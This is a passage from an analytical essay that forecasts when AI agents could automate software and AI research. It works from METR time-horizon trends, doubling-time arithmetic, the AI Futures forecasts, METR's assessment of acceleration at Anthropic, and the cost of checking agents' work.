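where log2(target / start) is the number of doublings still to come. Before using the formula, a forecaster has to choose a starting horizon, a success rate, a doubling time, and the horizon that counts as automation. If the date is meant to apply to real work, the forecaster also has to correct for the gap between tests and real work.

The table starts from two horizons. One is 40 hours, roughly the working week that METR reported in November 2026. The other is 16 minutes, Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

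| Start | Target | Doublings needed | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Working month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | Working year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 16 minutes | Working month | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |
| 16 minutes | Working year | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

The forecast counts from the date the developer releases the model, not the date METR publishes its measurement. If the count starts in autumn 2026, the same formula gives dates from April 2027 to April 2034.

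### Which choice moves the date most?

Suppose a forecaster starts from a task length of 40 hours, accepts a 50% success rate, assumes that the length doubles every 3.6 months, and defines automation as reaching tasks that take a working month. Automation would then be about 7 months away. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Start from 20 hours instead of 40 | 4 months |
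| Assume a doubling every 7 months | 7 months |
| Require 80% success, if the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon | 12 months |
| Require a working year instead of a month | 13 months |
| Start from 16 minutes, for 80% success on real work | 26 months |

The correction for real work has the largest effect, at 26 months, but 12 of those months come from requiring 80% success. The other 14 come from the gap itself, which is a factor of 15 in this example, or almost four doublings.

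An error of a factor of two in the starting or target task length moves the date by only one doubling time, but an error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling. The doubling time therefore matters most to forecasters who think automation is far off. Growth from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month would take 7 months longer with a doubling time of 7 months than with one of 3.6 months. Growth from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year would take almost four years longer.

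Forecasters may require a very long horizon on tests because tests are easier than real work. If they also start from 16 minutes, they correct for that gap twice, which is an easy mistake to make.

The horizon that counts as automation is the least certain choice, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its engineers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that the horizon has to be very long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she argues that longer projects are easier to divide, since several people can build different parts of a month-long project at the same time. If this holds for all large projects, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

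A 50% horizon of 40 hours is one doubling away from 80 hours. But "consistently" implies a success rate above 50%. With an 80% horizon of 4 hours today, reaching 80 hours at that success rate would take about 16 months. Cotra also expects that the division of labour won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

### When the 50% and 80% forecasts diverge

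If success curves are flattening, forecasts for 80% success fall further behind those for 50% over time. The table again starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. In the last column, the 80% horizon doubles every 4.3 months instead of every 3.6. These two numbers have the same ratio as the 80% and 50% doubling times in METR's uncorrected figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

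| Target | 50% success | 80% success, parallel shift | 80% success, flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 7 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| Working year | 20 months | 32 months | 38 months |

With a parallel shift, 80% success always comes 12 months after 50% success. With this mild flattening, the gap is 16 months for tasks that take a working month and 18 months for tasks that take a working year.

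OpenAI's internal records give a far more extreme result. In the last section's estimated curves for these records, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months and the 80% horizon about every 19 months. If both trends continue, success on month-long tasks would reach 50% in about two and a half years and 80% in almost fifteen years.

The 50% and 80% horizons can't both keep following their trends for that long. By the time the 50% horizon reached a month, the slope of the curve would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.26, and success on one-minute tasks would have dropped from 96% to 92%, so agents would have become worse at trivial work while learning to do month-long projects. More likely, the 80% horizon will start to grow faster or the 50% horizon more slowly, but seven months of data isn't enough to tell which.

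### Estimating horizons from the ECI

METR hasn't always had enough long tasks to measure the newest models, so some forecasters estimate the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to what METR counts as a working week.

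The index can also be converted into a doubling time for the 80% horizon. The AI Futures Project estimates that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year. At five points per doubling, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the conversion from scores to horizons came from METR's own measurements of earlier models. The conversion is also fixed and gives one horizon for each score, so a forecast made this way can't show flattening.

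### METR's extrapolation and AI 2027

METR made the best-known extrapolation in its original study of March 2025, predicting that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks" (quoted in Second Thoughts). The formula gives roughly the same timeline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and a working month is 7.4 doublings longer. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take a little over four years, until mid-2029.

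METR chose a 50% success rate and a month-long target for its forecast. It made the forecast conditional on the trend applying to real work, instead of estimating a correction for the difference. That condition is demanding because some real work is much messier than METR's tasks. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, while METR would rate writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

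*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, went much further. In one contributor's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research so much in 2027 that AI passes the human level around the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The important difference from METR's extrapolation is that better AI shortens the time to the next improvement, so the doubling time in the formula is no longer constant.

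Some of the scenario's authors expected slower progress than the scenario depicts. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the project's timelines model gave December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### How the AI Futures models work

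In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model projects effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, rather than extending the time horizon directly over calendar time. It uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute is needed to build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

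According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. He had changed two of the choices described above, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 and the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Starting from there, the simple formula gives an arrival date for an Automated Coder of autumn 2031 with the old choices and late 2029 with the new ones. The lower requirement accounts for about 9 of the 22 months between these dates, and the faster doubling for the other 13. Kokotajlo's medians are earlier than both dates, presumably because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking.

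By August, the forecasters trusted the time horizon less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it has "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting dates, because it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They also note strong disagreement about how much horizon growth will speed up.

They added two other measures. One is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method uses the same formula, with uplift minus 1 in place of the horizon. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

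The target is easier to define for uplift than for time horizons, but the starting value is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the same doubling time and target, starting from 4 instead of 1.04 moves the date from spring 2030 to autumn 2027.

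In the full model, Kokotajlo's three methods agreed closely, and he found this somewhat reassuring. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the forecasters concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Forecasters who used the same model with other inputs got later dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median for an Automated Coder | 90% chance by |
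|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The forecasts of November 2026

Less than three months later, the project moved its dates earlier again. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from 5 November, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

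In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development; Lifland's median had been around 2030. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

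They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI has enough research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
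| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations in the first four rows don't use the time horizon, and the horizon trend alone wouldn't produce these dates. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach about 870 hours, or five months of work, by the end of 2027. If the 80% horizon remained a tenth of that, it would be about 87 hours, still more than four doublings short of the one-year requirement that Kokotajlo set in April for coding alone. A forecast of automation in 2027 therefore assumes that progress will speed up or that automation needs a much shorter horizon than he thought.

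The methods agree fairly well, but this is weak support because they rely heavily on information from one company, Anthropic, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

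Research taste is also hard to measure. In the median run of the AI Futures Model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste on problems with checkable answers, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind their models that autumn. If taste on checkable problems doesn't carry over to choosing a research direction, the first method in the table starts from too high a level.

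### Forecasters with later dates

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the argument but considers the new dates too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also thinks forecasters who changed their minds because of METR's assessment should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been reporting faster progress.

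Thomas Kwa of METR gets a later date from a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. Kwa chose conservative assumptions and current rates of growth in computing power and algorithms. Even so, in most of his simulations, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035.

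The time-horizon trend would reach very long tasks well before Kwa's date. Even at seven months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to more than 30 years of work by late 2032. Kwa's date is later because he defines automation more strictly and makes cautious assumptions about what research requires.

Others expect obstacles that the models leave out. In August, Lifland moved his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead suspected that AI's reliability as a reasoner and its tendency to do what people intend might improve more slowly than its technical skill. He put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected a much longer wait. He named "actually making it work" as the bottleneck when the podcaster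 Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025, FutureSearch reports.

### How well have horizon forecasts done?

METR's 2025 extrapolation has been too slow so far. At one doubling every seven months, the 59-minute horizon of February 2025 would have reached 6 hours by September 2026. METR's figure of about a working week is nearly seven times as long, which puts models about 19 months ahead of that trend. But METR measured the working-week horizon on different tasks from the 59-minute one.

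Forecasts made around the start of 2026 were also too low. In a rough poll in late 2025, ten to twelve METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours, provided METR still reported a comparable figure. A horizon of one working week exceeds both thresholds. Events given a 29% chance often happen, so the poll wasn't badly wrong.

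Cotra's median forecast on 14 January was a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's 5-hour horizon and mostly relied on the old rule of about two doublings a year. The table shows what she would have got from each trend available at the time. The last column applies the same trends from the release of Opus 4.5 to early September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

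| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 26 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 32 hours |

The fastest trend came closest to METR's estimate of a working week, but it was still too slow. Cotra drew a similar lesson within weeks, after METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She wrote that using only the previous year's growth would probably have given a better forecast, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure is less than half of that. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours, so her revised guess may turn out slightly too high, but much closer than her first, which was too low.

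*AI 2027* has the most detailed record because it made many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided the actual pace of progress on each measure by the pace the scenario predicted. They found an overall pace of about 65%, which they revised to about 75% in July. By August, their estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and how they combined them. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

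AI's time horizon is still shorter than *AI 2027* predicted. According to Naam, the scenario had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months. Two months of work is about three doublings beyond METR's figure of a working week. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if AI speeds up research mainly by doing large numbers of short tasks that people assign and check. In that case, the time horizon is a poor guide to when research will accelerate. Otherwise, either the November estimate of the speed-up is too high or METR's tasks understate what the models can do.

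## Will the trend hold, speed up or slow down?

A forecast with a fixed doubling time assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about as hard as the last, and that developers keep working at the same pace. Either assumption could be wrong. The trend could speed up, because long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't, and AI may be speeding up its own development. It could also slow down, because some recent progress may have come from changes that developers can make only once.

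### Does each doubling get easier?

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect METR's time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should be able to use the same skills to complete tasks of several months. Similarly, people who can complete a one-year project can usually complete a two-year one, because the first year already requires them to plan, remember what they have tried and notice when something has gone wrong.

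The argument's premises are that each doubling of task length requires less additional ability than the one before, and that ability keeps rising at a steady pace or faster. If the requirements shrink fast enough, a model with finite ability could have an unlimited horizon. Suppose the next doubling takes one unit of ability and each later one takes 10% less than the one before. All future doublings would then take a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units. A model that gained 10 units would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length.

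The table applies this to a horizon of 40 hours that takes 3.6 months to double for the first time.

| Each doubling takes | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 123 hours | 320 hours | 1,600 hours | 6,200 hours |
| As long as the last | 127 hours | 400 hours | 4,100 hours | 41,000 hours |
| 10% less time than the last | 133 hours | 580 hours | 55,000 hours | No limit |

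After six months the three horizons differ by less than 10%, and after a year the longest is 1.8 times the shortest. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider than that, so we might not be able to tell which curve is right even after a year of new models. But the choice of curve greatly affects forecasts for later dates. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, rather than 10% less, the horizon would become unlimited after six years instead of three.

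The argument is about long tasks, but it holds even if newer models gain equally in log-odds at every task length. If difficulty levels off at long lengths, a series of these equal gains would make the horizon grow faster and faster.

METR's data offer little support for the first premise so far. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length from 30 minutes to 30 hours, with no sign of levelling off. People also have a limited horizon on these tasks. They succeeded on only about half of those that take 1.5 hours, although some may have given up on tasks they could have finished. The comparison with one-year projects may also mislead, because employers tend to give two-year projects to people who have already done well on shorter ones.

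An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including linear and hyperbolic ones, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

However, Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their arrival could have moved progress to a faster but still steady rate, whereas hyperbolic growth would keep accelerating. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than most estimates for 2024 and 2025, so the time horizon hasn't clearly accelerated again.

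### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even if every doubling is equally hard, doublings could come faster because AI is helping with the research. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

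METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the result quoted in The Indian Express, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

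The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got factors from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices in the analysis. The 95% interval therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration if other factors were important at the start.

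Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar number by calculating how much faster algorithms must improve for overall progress to double. She assumes progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of it and compute growth doesn't change, they must improve three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times.

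Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Her estimate assumes the twofold speed-up from the start, so it isn't independent evidence of acceleration. It does imply that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old pace.

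Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence, but Anthropic accepts the broad conclusion. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic, in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, says it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the earlier pace. Anthropic has the best data on the question, but it also benefits if investors believe it is speeding up, because it is about to sell shares.

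The acceleration isn't yet visible in METR's time horizons. In earlier models, the 80% horizon doubled with each fixed gain in index points, so twice the pace on the index should halve the doubling time, from about 3.5 months to less than two. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. The index and METR's estimate could both be correct, because an average over several years would hide a recent change, and the horizon figures cover several developers. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's, so the conversion from index points to horizons may not apply to Anthropic's index.

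METR's finding is about the pace of progress on well-specified tasks in general. Faster progress would bring gains sooner at every task length, but an index that gives each model a single score can't show whether performance improved most on long tasks.

### A faster pace or a single jump?

Toby Ord reads the scores differently, according to 80,000 Hours. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

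Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the year from October 2025. On Ord's reading, 14 of those points came from the underlying trend and five from the one-time jump. The index would rise by about 14 points the next year if he is right, and by 19 if the faster pace continues.

The unreleased models are some evidence against Ord. Mowshowitz thinks a single step at Mythos can explain the public models' scores, but not once the later internal models are included. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but readers can't see the rest of that evidence.

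Anthropic may also have been catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, which matches Ord's figure but for a different reason. METR suggests this may be because benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A company can improve faster than the leaders for a while by copying known methods, but copying can't extend the leaders' trend. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to undermine METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

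Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that other sceptics, including OpenAI's David Holtz and Google DeepMind's Seb Krier, have questioned the result. They object that the public report lacks empirical rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

METR's finding on training compute only partly answers the second objection, because companies also use compute to run experiments and the agents that help researchers. If Anthropic ran many more experiments, progress could have sped up without faster growth in training compute or much help from AI. METR had access to some of the relevant data, but its analysis of the possible bottlenecks is redacted.

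There is no obvious reason why catching up or higher spending would help more with long tasks than with short ones. If they explain most of the acceleration, the time horizon could still grow quickly for a while, but there would be less reason to expect further acceleration.

### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research without causing progress to accelerate indefinitely. Suppose each gain of 10 index points takes 50% more research effort than the last. If a gain lets AI raise research effort by 80%, the next one takes 17% less time, and progress accelerates. If it raises effort by 20%, the next gain takes 25% longer. Raising total effort by 50%, which would keep the pace steady, would take 2.25 times as much labour in Cotra's square-root model with fixed compute for experiments.

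*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each. The first is how much extra research labour a more capable model provides. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he previously believed, because AI's contribution grew a lot while the index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress.

The second stage concerns how much that extra labour helps when compute for experiments is limited. METR's results count against the extreme view that labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. But they don't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover or use them until training runs grew.

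The third stage is how much capability additional research effort produces. Davidson is also slightly more optimistic about this stage, because some of the recent progress may have come from improvements being easier to find. The less of the speed-up one attributes to AI, the more optimistic one should become about this stage, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours continued acceleration but says it "could still go either way". METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the conclusion. A bottleneck that appears only when progress is several times faster than today would be hard to detect while progress is only twice as fast as it used to be.

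### The boost from reinforcement learning

The forecast post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used only a small part of their training compute. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, would multiply its compute by 50 without increasing the total. From 50%, the share can at most double, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

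The post predicted that this would slow the time horizon's growth back to a doubling every seven months, with the slowdown starting in 2026 and complete in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still have left the horizon about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would have. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown in 2026, but it doesn't rule one out in 2027.

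One commenter on the post saw signs of a temporary boost in METR's 80% horizons, with little progress after GPT-4, then fast growth until OpenAI's o3, then a return to the earlier rate. METR has since corrected its 80% horizons, and a few failures on short tasks can distort them, so this pattern isn't strong evidence of a temporary boost.

The end of the boost might affect long tasks more than short ones. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing, which greatly increased the number of steps they could complete in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so short programming tasks might lose as much from a slowdown as long ones. Vague tasks would lose less because they benefited less.

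### Limits on total compute

According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold each year. The post argues that this pace can't last much beyond 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars.

If progress depends on compute, a slowdown in compute growth could greatly slow the growth of the horizon. Suppose compute grows 3.5-fold a year while the horizon grows tenfold, and each doubling of compute keeps multiplying the horizon by the same factor. If compute growth then fell to 50% a year, the horizon would take about 11 months to double. Growth would slow at every task length, and there would be no reason to expect the success curve to change shape.

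The recent trend suggests that horizon growth may depend less closely on compute growth. Horizon growth accelerated after 2024 without a similar acceleration in compute because developers found a more efficient way to use compute, and they may find others. METR found that AI now speeds up algorithmic research, but compute would still limit progress if testing new algorithms also requires it.

### What long tasks cost

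Some of the growth may come from using more computation on each task. Ord has argued that this has been the main cause of recent gains, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has disputed that. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that, if Ord is right, progress will soon return to its rate before 2024. But greater use of computation can't explain all of the growth, since newer models did better than older ones even when McFadyen and colleagues gave both the same token budget.

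The cost of running agents on long tasks isn't necessarily an obstacle, since people also cost more when they work longer. With Claude Fable 5's budget and success rate in the Remote Labor Index, a client who paid for every attempt, including failed ones, would spend up to about $950 per completed project. A freelancer charging $33 an hour would cost about the same for a project of average length. If the agent's success rate rose, it would quickly become much cheaper than the freelancer.

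Computing costs are a particular problem for long tasks if they grow faster than task length. For instance, if an agent has to reread its whole record at every step, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Developers can reduce this work by storing earlier computations or summarising the record, although a summary may omit something the agent needs later.

Training an AI agent on long tasks may be harder than having it do them. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person and needs 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, one after another. If each task takes a person 40 hours, each round takes 8 hours and the training takes 33 days. If each task takes a working year of 2,000 hours, each round takes 400 hours and the training takes more than four and a half years. More chips would allow more attempts at once, but they wouldn't shorten a round much.

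Compute also limits the number of attempts. If the horizon grows tenfold a year and compute grows 3.5-fold, each year developers can run only about a third as many attempts at horizon-length tasks as the year before. This assumes that the compute needed per hour of human work stays the same.

Feedback on long tasks is also often slow or unclear, and developers can learn little from a single verdict at the end about which of thousands of decisions caused the result. They can score intermediate steps, but they must know in advance what good progress looks like.

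These problems matter much less if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. The argument for faster-than-exponential growth also depends on this. If planning and error correction learned on one-day tasks work equally well on month-long projects, developers don't need to train on many month-long projects. Otherwise, they need long tasks for training just as those tasks become most expensive.

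### What could distinguish the explanations in 2027?

A change in the overall doubling time would support several of these arguments at once. More specific observations are needed to separate them:

| Argument | Tasks affected | Evidence for it in 2027 | Evidence against it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks need few new skills | Long ones most | Difficulty rises less per doubling above 30 hours than below | Difficulty rises at least as steeply above 30 hours |
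| AI speeds up research more and more | All checkable tasks | Progress accelerates again without faster growth in compute or staff | The pace stays the same or falls while AI does more of the research |
| Anthropic had a one-off jump or caught up | All lengths | Anthropic's progress slows towards 1.4 times its old pace or less | Later models keep up the doubled pace and other developers accelerate too |
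| Higher spending on experiments explains the speed-up | All lengths | Progress slows when growth in experiment compute slows | Progress stays fast with little growth in experiment compute |
| The boost from reinforcement learning ends | Checkable tasks, perhaps long ones most | The doubling time rises towards 7 months | It stays below 4 months after reinforcement learning's share of compute levels off |
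| Total compute limits progress | All lengths | Horizon growth slows in step with compute | Compute growth slows but horizon growth doesn't |
| Spending per task drives the gains | Long ones most | Horizons grow much more slowly at a fixed budget | They grow as fast at a fixed budget |
| Training on long tasks is too costly or lacks feedback | Long and vague ones most | Gains on month-long tasks fall behind gains on day-long ones | Training on day-long tasks brings equal gains on month-long ones |

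Some of this evidence should arrive within weeks, when Anthropic plans to publish an analysis of its own pace of progress, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. To separate the explanations, the analysis would need to include the compute used for both experiments and training, and the scores of successive models given the same budget.

A slowdown could also be deliberate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If developers do so, longer doubling times in 2027 would be weak evidence that long tasks had become harder to master.

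## What would longer time horizons mean for automating jobs?

If METR's trend continues, AI agents will soon complete half of the month-long software tasks in its tests. That wouldn't mean a company could automate half of its month-long work. People would still have to check the agents' work, redo the failures and do whatever the agents can't, and companies would need time to adopt new tools. But agents could be useful before their horizons reach a month, because large projects can often be split into shorter pieces.

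### Do long projects need long horizons?

Ajeya Cotra argues that AI agents could handle large projects before their time horizons reach the length of those projects. Her argument depends on how human work can be divided. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence, several people can't usefully debug one failing test together. A simple browser game, which takes about a day to write, is a little easier to divide, but whoever writes the game's rules keeps needing to know how the graphics work. In a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may not divide this way.

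Her colleague Tom Cunningham has therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. The two times have been similar on METR's tasks so far, but they could diverge on longer projects. If team time limits agents, METR's horizon, which is based on one person's time, could start to grow faster than exponentially.

Splitting long projects into shorter tasks could bring automation forward by about a year. A six-month project takes one person about 1,000 hours. If it can be split into 80-hour tasks, agents need 3.6 fewer doublings of their time horizon, which saves 13 months at METR's latest pace. But Cotra thinks planning the split might itself be a two-month task. Agents that also did the planning would then need a horizon of about 330 hours, and splitting the project would save only about 6 months. If people did the planning instead,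 agents could start sooner, but the company would save at most two-thirds of the labour.

Splitting a project into pieces makes success more likely only if bad pieces can be found and redone before others depend on them. If agents complete each of 12 pieces 80% of the time and nobody checks the results, all 12 will be right only 7% of the time.

### When does delegation save time?

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the 8-hour tasks it gets, and a person checks every result and redoes the failures by hand. If checking takes 1 hour, the person spends that hour on every task and another 8 hours on half of them. That averages 5 hours per task, so delegation saves 3 hours. If checking takes 5 hours, the average is 9 hours, and the person would be better off without the agent.

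If an agent has a success rate p on a task of length T, and checking its work takes time c, the average human time is c + (1 − p)T. Delegation saves time only when this is less than T, which means that the checking time divided by the task length must be less than the agent's success rate.

| Success on 8-hour tasks | Human time if checking takes 1 hour | Human time if checking takes 5 hours | Checking time at which delegation stops saving time |
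|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours | 6.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 7.6 hours |

At a 50% success rate, agents would only halve the human time even if checking their work took no time. As agents become more reliable, checking accounts for most of the remaining human time.

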